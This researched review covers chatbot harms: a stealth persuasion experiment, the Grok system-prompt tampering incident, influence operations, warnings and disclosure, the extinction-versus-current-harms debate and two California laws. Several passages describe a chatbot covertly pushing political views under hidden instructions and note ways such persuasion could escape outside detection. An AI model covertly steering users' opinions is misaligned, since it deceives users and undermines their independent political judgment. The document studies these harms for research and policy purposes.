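Greater exposure to persuasion did not shift opinions further either. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot to persuade them, then compared the top and bottom thirds of the stealth group. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the bottom third had 0.78.

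A passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named UBI totalled 54 words, about a quarter of the 212 in the overt chat. The timing also favoured the overt conversation, because the survey measured its effect straight afterwards, while many of the stealth mentions were weeks old. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to mention UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the stealth effect after the same correction was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the overt effect. This figure is rough because those people may have differed from the rest in other ways, but it suggests that some of the gap between the stealth and overt effects comes from fading rather than covertness.

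An earlier test on the same service supports this reading. During the familiarisation period, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. The difference fell to 0.10 three weeks later and to a negligible 0.03 by the final survey. A hidden instruction can therefore persuade people who spend a whole conversation on the topic, at least for a few weeks.

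### What users noticed

The stealth chatbot's persuasion was restrained, but some users noticed it. On a five-point scale, the stealth group agreed slightly more than users of the ordinary chatbot that their chatbot was trying to persuade them (by about 0.13 points) and that it felt biased (by about 0.12). They were also less willing to recommend it (by 0.13 points) or keep using it (by 0.14).

These differences are small, and the researchers treat them as exploratory. The overt chat made people about twelve times more suspicious of an attempt to persuade them. The stealth group trusted the service as much as other users did and sent about as many messages. But participants had a financial reason to keep using it, so the experiment could not show how many paying customers a company would lose.

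To get a bigger effect, a company would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and either would make the persuasion easier to notice. To test how appealing a more forceful chatbot would be, Velez and colleagues generated overtly persuasive replies to 437 messages that had led the stealth chatbot to mention UBI. A reward model scored the stealth replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the overt ones. The commercial pressure that can encourage sycophancy may therefore also discourage open propaganda.

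The experiment could overstate how well stealth persuasion would work in practice. The researchers tested one issue on which people were easy to persuade, paid participants to chat regularly, and prompted them with economic topics. They would expect an even smaller effect on a divisive issue or in a prominent election.

The study could also understate how persuasive a determined company could make a chatbot. The researchers gave the model a cautious instruction, fed it no biased sources, and did no extra training to make it persuasive, although such training increased persuasiveness by as much as half in the *Science* study. Participants had used the service for only about four weeks beforehand and had agreed to a study that might expose them to persuasive material. Someone who has relied on the same chatbot for years might be less guarded.

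### How often people raise politics

A chatbot has its best opportunity to persuade when the user brings up politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives figures for 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last full week of September:

| Subject of conversation | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined | 5.75% |
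| Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | about 0.01% |
| Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules | about 0.002% |

The share of conversations counted as political depends heavily on the definition. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used Anthropic's public data for April and May 2026, which sort conversations by main subject. It found that about 0.5% were about politics, roughly the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. These figures imply that about 0.015% of all conversations ended in political advice, which is close to Anthropic's 0.01% even though not all of that advice concerned a vote.

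The figures also depend on the date. Free Systems estimated that a primary election raised a state's share of political conversations by about 20%. The November general election had a far larger effect. On Election Day, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, about ten times the September level. In 2024, election activity made up just over 1% of Claude's use in the weeks before the presidential vote, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*, but that figure also includes use through other companies' products.

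Velez and colleagues finished their experiment at the end of September, so they missed this surge. They argue that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and so the hardest to persuade. That may hold for party politics, but it fits less well with another Anthropic finding, that users were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding how to vote on judicial races and ballot measures. Even engaged voters may know little about these.

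Claude may also not be representative of other chatbots. In April 2026 surveys by Epoch AI, a research group, only about 4% of American adults said they had used it in the previous week. Grok, which answers questions publicly on the social network X, probably gets more political questions, but its developer, xAI, has released no comparable figures.

### Grok in May 2025

The best-known case of a chatbot raising politics unprompted began on 14 May 2025, when Grok started inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. When a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, for example, Grok's answer turned to South Africa. The episode lasted a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

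xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the chatbot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that someone had got around its process for reviewing such changes, and it promised to add checks, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. It did not say what had happened to whoever was responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI had given the same explanation for an incident that February, The Decoder (2025) noted, and it later put Grok's system prompts online. In July it removed another directive after Grok had started calling itself "MechaHitler", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

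The May episode shows that one person with access can change what a popular chatbot tells its users within hours. It is much weaker evidence about persuasion, because nobody measured whether any user came to believe the claims. Grok's replies were the kind of forced mention that Velez and colleagues tried to avoid, and they were so out of place that they drew ridicule and a quick reversal.

The public learns only about attempts that somebody notices, so the Grok case can't show how common subtler ones are. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, so outsiders could look for it by sending the same questions every week and checking whether the answers start to favor one side. They would have more trouble detecting it if the chatbot pushed different users in different directions, as Velez and colleagues' chatbot did, or if it acted only on what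 it remembered about a user.

### Campaigns and influence operations

In most documented political misuse of chatbots, people use a chatbot to write material that they publish elsewhere, so their intended audience never talks to the chatbot. OpenAI regularly reports on accounts it has banned for running covert influence operations, which it defines as deceptive attempts to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them.

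In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). But the user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, and OpenAI concluded that the effort was large and well funded. One chatbot's refusal may achieve little, because OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that groups running such operations may use different models at different stages of their work, alongside ordinary websites and social media accounts.

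Two later cases show how such groups use chatbot-written text. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably based in China, that prompted ChatGPT in Chinese for social media posts in English and Chinese. Part of its campaign opposed building data centres in the United States. In August OpenAI banned Russian accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, describes the institute as a fake think tank that used AI-written posts and an invented "sovereignty" index to look credible while it spread pro-Russian narratives.

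Persuasion trials are a poor guide to these operations. A chatbot persuades by giving one person a lot of relevant information in reply, while a social media post has to compete with thousands of others for attention. AI makes such posts cheaper to write but does not get them more readers. OpenAI's reports cover only the accounts it caught, so they can't be used to estimate how many operations exist.

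The *New York Times* reported in July 2026 that ordinary politicians were trying to change what chatbots say about them. One method is to publish web pages designed for chatbots to find and repeat, a practice known as generative engine optimisation. This could avoid the first bottleneck in the UBI experiment, because the material would reach people who had already asked about the politician. Velez and colleagues think biased sources could have larger effects than they measured, but they did not test this.

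### Familiarity and personalisation

People may trust a chatbot more as they get used to it, or as it gains information about them. To separate these two effects, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, and another's received a profile based on a long survey about the person's life and character. The third group's chatbot had no profile of the user and no record of earlier conversations.

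All three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more competent and useful, at about the same rate. Repeated contact therefore mattered more than personalisation. After the first session, both groups with a personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice than the third group, though the gap narrowed over the week. The chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember in that first session, so the researchers suspect that the instructions to personalise had changed how it wrote.

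Personalisation did have some effects. People revealed more about themselves to the chatbot that remembered them, and in a separate task at the end they accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, though no more of its impossible ones. After five days, people who had used either the chatbot that remembered them or the unpersonalised one were less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those who had used the survey-based chatbot were not, perhaps because it relied on a ready-made profile of the user and so seemed more like a machine.

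Akbulut and colleagues did not test political persuasion. Every participant used a chatbot, so some of the change over the week may have come from answering the same questions every day. Still, their results match the *Science* study, in which personalising the arguments made little difference. Any advantage everyday chatbots have over the unfamiliar ones in trials probably comes from habit. The UBI experiment offers only a hint of this. The stealth effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who already trusted the service and 0.021 among those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

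### Warnings and disclosure

A short warning can protect people from a persuasive chatbot, at least for one conversation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read that language models can sound convincing without being accurate or balanced, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. A chatbot then argued against each participant's view on housing policy in the first experiment, and on one of 15 political questions in the second.

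In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no significant difference. Across both versions of the warning, opinions changed 48% less than without a warning. The warnings may have reduced persuasion by more than that. The chatbot usually argued against people's first answer, so some of the change was probably the usual drift away from extreme answers, which no warning could have prevented.

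The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI. But Orchinik and Rand did not test whether it would also make people resist accurate information, such as a correction of a false rumour. Participants read the warning just before they talked with the chatbot, whereas a daily user might soon forget it or stop noticing it.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) similarly found that the average shift fell from about 13 points to 6.3 when participants were told that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Telling them only that it was an AI made no difference. Cheng and colleagues also found that an AI label did not weaken the effect of a sycophantic reply.

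People who knew the chatbot's purpose found it colder and more manipulative, and thought worse of the campaign behind it. Campaigns therefore have a reason not to disclose their aims, and a company with a hidden agenda is unlikely to reveal it. A general warning has an advantage because schools or election officials could give it without the company's cooperation.

### When a small effect matters

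Velez and colleagues note that even an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. Suppose 30% of voters use a chatbot that quietly supports a ballot measure, half of those users start out opposed, and one in 100 of the opponents switches sides. The measure's share of the vote would rise by

0.30 × 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.0015, or 0.15 percentage points.

The gap between the two sides would change by twice as much, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Few elections are that close, but in 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million.

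The experiment's best estimate for UBI is one in 100, but the true figure could be zero. Opinions on well-known candidates would be harder to change. However, the experiment measured opinions at the end of eight ordinary weeks, when many of the mentions were old. A company that acted just before polling day would reach people when they were asking about politics most often, and the effect would have little time to fade.

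Scale also matters. A provider with 300 million users that changed the minds of one in 100 would influence three million people. Political campaigns can reach large audiences too, but their opponents can run their own adverts. Opponents cannot reply within a chatbot's private conversations, so they would have to make their case elsewhere. Competition between chatbots offers some protection if users notice the bias and leave.

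Voters are probably most exposed to chatbot persuasion in obscure contests, such as a judicial election or a technical ballot measure. They have few opinions about these contests, hear little from either side, and are more likely to ask a chatbot how to vote. A biased answer would be closer to the overt conversation in the UBI experiment than to the stealth one, because the voter would have raised the subject and would be reading a full reply. Researchers could test this by randomly varying how a chatbot describes real ballot measures, but this could change the result of a vote.

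## Whether concern about extinction takes attention from current harms

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. In experiments with 10,800 people, such warnings did not consistently reduce concern about current harms. Their effect on newspapers, research budgets and governments is much less certain, because hardly anyone has measured it.

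### The distraction claim

The claim became prominent in 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. On 28 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training more powerful systems. Three days later, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for AI-made media, but objected that it addressed none of the existing harms, which they listed as worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power among a few people.

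In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The following month, the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a journal article that disputes the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

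Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accused the companies more directly, writing in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that corporate labs use pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* features a paper by ethicists who also blame reporters for inviting predictions of disaster.

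These critics variously worry that the focus on extinction draws public concern, press coverage, research money and talent, and legislation away from current harms. Evidence about one of these is little help in judging the others, because a person can become more worried about both kinds of risk, but the same grant money can't be spent on both.

Gebru and colleagues also describe how talk of extinction could do harm without distracting anyone. They argue that describing AI systems as powerful minds leads people to imagine a sentient being behind the text and to trust it uncritically. If they are right, such talk might make users more willing to believe a chatbot that claims to be conscious. Chatbots often made that claim in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected. Nobody appears to have tested whether talk of extinction makes users more likely to believe it.

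### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

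Each experiment had four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would not differ between groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, benefits, and immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The researchers used three measures:

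- capability, or how likely AI was to cause the problem or be able to cause it;
- likelihood, or how likely the problem was to occur within ten years;
- impact, or how significant it would be if it did occur.

The existential headlines made people more concerned about existential risk. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows the change in those ratings, in points:

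| Measure of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Capability (scale of 1 to 10) | not measured | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (scale of 1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact (scale of 1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and corrected for the number of tests, because with that many, three or four would look statistically significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. Of the changes in the table, only the rise of 0.18 remained significant after the correction.

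The fall of 0.42 is the only result that supports the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger third experiment found a small rise instead, so the fall may well have been chance. But the two experiments differed in that people rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind in the second and all of them in the third.

In the third experiment, people in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and rated AI as more capable of causing them. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not necessarily make people less alert to present ones.

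The experiments may not have captured distraction in the everyday sense of not thinking about a problem at all, because a survey question about bias makes people think about it. Participants read five headlines once, whereas the public has seen years of coverage. The experiments also took place before the first wave of reports about chatbot-related delusions, so they mainly tested whether extinction stories reduce concern about older problems such as bias and job losses.

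### From individual worry to institutions

Institutions could neglect current harms even if nobody becomes less concerned about them. Public concern has no fixed total, but a minister's time and a company's testing budget are limited. Suppose a company has ten safety testers, and its managers, newly worried about bioweapons, move three of them off sycophancy. The company would then do less about sycophancy, even if the public became twice as worried about it that year. A survey of the general public is a poor guide to such decisions because only a few people make them.

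The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who co-writes the newsletter AI Snake Oil, distinguishes the effect on individual opinion from the effect on the campaigns that influence policy. In March 2023, his newsletter attacked the pause letter in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. He has since said that he was wrong to think concern about extinction distracts from current harms, and that he changed his mind well before Hoes and Gilardi published. In his view, campaigners on extinction and campaigners on current harms have often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were unwilling to work together. He gives examples, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but no systematic comparison. Freire, Nahon and colleagues, however, treat the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention as an open question in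 *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026).

### Press coverage and funding

No published count appears to show whether stories about extinction have replaced stories about current harms. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI often discusses existential themes, but those stories might have replaced sport or celebrity news rather than stories about current harms. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same newspapers for several years and check whether coverage of current harms fell when coverage of extinction rose.

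In 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, used Google searches as a rough measure of public attention. Searches for "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias" and "copyright" were all more common after that spring's surge in media coverage of extinction than before it. Because interest in AI of every kind was growing, he used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that general growth. Most of the estimated effects were too small to distinguish from zero. He estimated that interest in extinction lowered interest in copyright by 0.3 standard deviations and raised interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, by the same amount. Grunewald called this weak evidence, because the model left out other things that could have affected searches.

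He also looked at grants. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, nearly four times as much per year. The foundation's yearly support for the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. These grants show that at least one large donor did not stop funding work on current harms when extinction was in the news, but foundations can take months to change what they fund.

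There seems to be no complete record comparing spending on current harms with spending on catastrophic risk up to 2026. Even with such a record, it would be hard to prove that work on catastrophic risk had taken money from work on current harms, because donors who fear extinction might otherwise have given to causes unrelated to AI.

### What researchers publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five leading companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "sycophancy", "persuasion" and "addictive". After dividing the credit for papers shared between institutions, they found only 6 matching papers from companies and 16 from universities. None was about addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

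Strauss and colleagues blame the gap on commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology. In their view, people who fear extinction see the model itself as the source of danger, and so neglect what happens when the public uses it. This is a recent version of the distraction claim, supported with figures, but the figures measure the gap and not its cause. The 6 papers from companies and the 16 from universities each make up 0.4% of their group's output. If commercial pressure were the main reason, the universities should have had a higher share. Strauss and colleagues argue that the ideology had spread to universities too. That would fit the figures, but so would a lack of interest in the subject before the GPT-4o update.

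Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that some of the early research on sycophancy came from Anthropic. It was alignment research, a field they trace to fears of extinction. In this case, concern about future systems helped produce knowledge about a current harm.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) identified 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics among 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They associate safety with control and existential risk, and ethics with fairness and present harms. Using keywords, they classified 2,874 papers as safety only, 2,959 as ethics only and 609 as both. Safety papers therefore did not outnumber ethics papers at these conferences, though ethics research might have grown faster without safety research.

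They also found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. If few people move between fields, safety cannot be growing mainly by recruiting established ethicists, but the two fields may still compete for students and jobs. The fields overlap more than you would expect from the collaboration figure, since 51% of authors with at least two papers in the collection had work that matched keywords from both.

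### Harms missing from government agendas

*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) argues that distraction from current harms is visible in what governments choose to discuss. It criticises the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process for concentrating on technical safety and speculative catastrophes. It argues that this focus creates a "visibility gap" that hides harms for which there is already evidence.

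One paper reviewed 167 others on the risks of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, to show what was missing. Bias and prejudice appeared in 42.5% of the papers, misinformation in 26.9%, overdependence on AI in 6.6%, and extreme or catastrophic risk in about 1%. The paper also cited cases of users who had harmed themselves after toxic exchanges with chatbots, well before the lawsuits against OpenAI.

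The summit's agenda supports their complaint. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and only one covered threats to democracy, rights and fairness. Grunewald counted this as some evidence that extinction risk had crowded out current harms, although the organisers had said that other national and international processes were better suited to those harms. There might also have been no summit without the fear of catastrophe, so removing that fear would not necessarily have led to a discussion of bias.

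The 1% figure understates how much scholars had written about catastrophe. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues began with hand-picked papers on algorithmic harms, and their database search left out books and reports, where much of the writing on extinction appears. If the figure is even roughly right, it is some evidence against the distraction claim, because it would mean that few academics had turned from current harms to catastrophe by 2023.

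### The argument, premise by premise

Most statements of the distraction claim appeared in opinion pieces that did not spell out how the distraction was supposed to happen. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument in two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
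2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is over whether the premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion in 2023, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear of extinction, and that investors could fund work on current harms as well. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played down risks. Swoboda and colleagues note that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and suspended the feature, which they take as evidence that companies do not steer discussion towards the future.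 They make a similar case about politicians, citing Biden's order, which covered bias and fraud, and California's governor, who signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

They also reject the second premise, because attention to one danger need not reduce attention to another. They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, removing prejudiced text from training data might reduce bias but do little to prevent extinction, so a developer might have to choose where to direct its effort.

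Their analysis shows that critics had asserted the four effects without demonstrating them, but the effects may still exist. A company that apologises for an embarrassing product may still prefer to discuss the distant future with legislators. One governor and one president are also a small sample, and the evidence on attention and funding comes largely from Grunewald. The reconstruction of the critics' argument requires all four effects, though any one might be enough to cause some distraction. It also leaves out competition for researchers and grants, perhaps the most direct way one concern could crowd out another.

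Risto Uuk, a member of the team, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. His affiliation is a reason to check the evidence carefully, but not to reject the argument.

### Whether the two concerns help each other

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes often about extinction risk, thinks that worrying about one kind of AI harm usually makes people worry more about others. People who learn of a new danger from a technology seldom conclude that its other dangers are smaller. He also thinks that most measures against one kind of harm either help with others or make no difference to them.

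He allows some exceptions. A fixed budget forces a choice, and some quick fixes for today's systems would not work on stronger ones. In politics, opponents may pick the weakest of several warnings and ignore the rest. He thinks the sharpest conflicts are between the catastrophic risks themselves. For example, a government might take control of AI to keep it safe, which would increase the danger that a few people gain too much power.

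Hoes and Gilardi's results support Mowshowitz's point that headlines about existential risk did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. He goes too far in regarding the results as close to definitive and in believing that the headlines clearly increased this concern, since most of the increases could have been due to chance.

People on both sides of the debate have called for work on current harms as well as extinction risk. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 *TIME* article, Brauner and Chan argued that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. VentureBeat reported in *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* that Alondra Nelson, a former Biden administration official, cited a working group that wanted urgent attention for both present harms and uncertain future ones. Gebru had also signed the statement that prompted Nelson's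 remarks.

### The reverse worry

Some people who fear extinction have the opposite complaint, that attention to current harms has hindered their work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote a 2025 book on the subject with Nate Soares, has said that "modern small issues that obviously wouldn't kill everyone" derailed efforts to prevent extinction. Mowshowitz argues that campaigns on AI ethics have damaged the cause in Washington, where the Trump administration and many in Congress came to dislike the word "safety".

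A reader who replied to Mowshowitz suggested that halting AI development would prevent many smaller harms as well as extinction, while fixing a smaller harm would not prevent extinction. The reader added that fixing smaller harms might make extinction more likely if it took money and talent from alignment and made companies look responsible enough to continue developing AI.

None of these complaints was specifically about delusions or persuasion, and there appear to be no figures on whether work on chatbot harms has drawn staff or money from work on catastrophic risks. Such figures would be hard to interpret. For example, the UK AI Security Institute helped run the largest trial of political persuasion. The trial used resources that could have gone to research on bioweapons, but it also measured an ability that a hostile AI might use on the people overseeing it.

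Hoes and Gilardi's data could help show whether reading about immediate harms reduces concern about extinction, because one group read only about those harms. But the tests in their article concern the existential headlines, and a finding that extinction stories do not reduce concern about bias does not show that stories about bias do not reduce concern about extinction.

Current harms may even help people who campaign against catastrophe. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper by the European think tank CFG and two partner organisations, argues that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and do not see how the danger relates to their own lives. The paper finds that concern rises when the message is about something closer, such as losing a job. Soares takes a similar approach when he uses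 Adam Raine's death as a warning about stronger systems.

### One field or two

If research on current harms and research on catastrophe belonged to a single field, there would be less reason to see them as rivals. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, compare three definitions of that field:

- The Safety Conception includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI.
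- The Catastrophic Conception includes only or mainly research on catastrophic harm from future systems.
- The Engineering Conception includes only research that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating their probability.

They favour the first definition, partly because the other two exclude work that nearly everyone regards as AI safety. Most technical research studies existing models and applies to harms of any size. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because its training data contained both, so a definition based on the size of the harm would separate two problems with the same cause. The engineering definition would exclude philosophical work on whether an intelligent machine would seek power.

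Their other reason is practical. If only catastrophic harms count as safety issues, funders will overlook work on smaller harms, and governments will not consult the people who know about them. Companies could also advertise their commitment to safety while resisting rules on the products they already sell. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore want shared conferences and want AI companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

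Even their broad definition would not cover all of AI ethics. They accept that questions about who may legitimately hold power, or what justice requires for people AI has harmed, are not only about reducing harm. Some critics who make the distraction claim care about these questions.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also consider the fear that research on catastrophe would lose its priority in a broader field. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. Funders who judge projects on merit will still choose it if it prevents more harm than other work, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it does not.

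That reply does not settle the main disagreement, because judgments of merit depend heavily on how likely people think extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 10% will see most spending on sycophancy as a diversion unless it also helps to control stronger systems, while someone who puts it near zero will think the same of spending on preventing extinction. For this reason, Grunewald came to believe that the argument over distraction was unimportant and that people should argue about the size of the risks instead.

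## How laws and company policies treat the two concerns

In autumn 2025, California enacted a law on companion chatbots and another on catastrophic risk from the most powerful models, two weeks apart. Neither law mentions delusions. A year later, states were suing OpenAI over both dangers in the same complaints. Lawmakers can evidently act on both concerns, but a rule written for one seldom covers the other.

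### Two Californian laws

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which are systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations.

| | SB 243 | SB 53 |
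|---|---|---|
| Signed | 13 October 2025 | 29 September 2025 |
| Who must comply | Anyone offering a companion chatbot in California | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Keep a protocol against suicide and self-harm content; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model |
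| Reports to the state | Yearly count of referrals to crisis services, from July 2027 | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Who can enforce it | Anyone injured by a violation | Only the state's Attorney General |
| Penalty per violation | Actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater | Up to $1 million |

SB 243 has no minimum size for companies or models. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, so a general assistant like ChatGPT probably counts as a companion chatbot even though OpenAI does not market it as one.

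The suicide protocol protects users of every age, but most of the other duties apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor. The typical patient with AI-associated psychosis at Vanderbilt was in their late twenties, and an operator would not have had to remind Allan Brooks, who was 47, to take breaks. Operators must also disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human, but this would do little for someone who knows they are talking to an AI and believes it has become conscious.

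SB 53 leaves out delusions for a different reason. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. A faulty update that made a thousand users psychotic by flattering them would probably not meet this definition, because flattery is not one of the three.

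The training threshold could also exclude such an update. OpenAI has never published how much computation it used to train GPT-4o, the model in most of the known cases, but Epoch AI roughly estimated it at 4 × 10^25 operations, less than half the Californian threshold.

The two laws also rely on different people to enforce them. Under SB 243, an injured user can sue without waiting for the state, but must show that a violation caused the injury, which is also a problem in the private injury suits. SB 53 requires no proof of injury to penalise a large developer for failing to publish its framework. But the maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue, so the threat of bad publicity may matter more.

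### Who wanted them

SB 53 followed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of a stricter bill on catastrophic risk. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills and based the new one on recommendations from experts Newsom had convened, according to Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI opposed it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that industry lobbying weakened the bill before it passed. An earlier version, for example, would have required independent audits from 2030.

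SB 243 had different origins. *Senate Third Reading* (2025), a California legislative analysis, describes it as "author-sponsored", meaning that no outside group sponsored it, and gives its purpose as addressing emotional manipulation by companion chatbots. Megan Garcia, who had sued Character.AI over her son's death, supported the bill. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, withdrew its support after amendments that it thought weakened the bill. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that the group had backed, which would have kept children from using many companion chatbots.

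In both cases, Newsom rejected a strong bill and signed a milder one. If the two concerns had been competing for a fixed amount of political attention, the first law might have delayed the second. The more visible conflict was between each law's supporters and companies that wanted fewer obligations. But this is only one state in one year, and California has unusually large legislative staffs.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. The order also called for a national framework that would override state AI laws, except those protecting children. A law like SB 243 is therefore politically safer than one like SB 53, at least where it concerns minors.

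### What happened next

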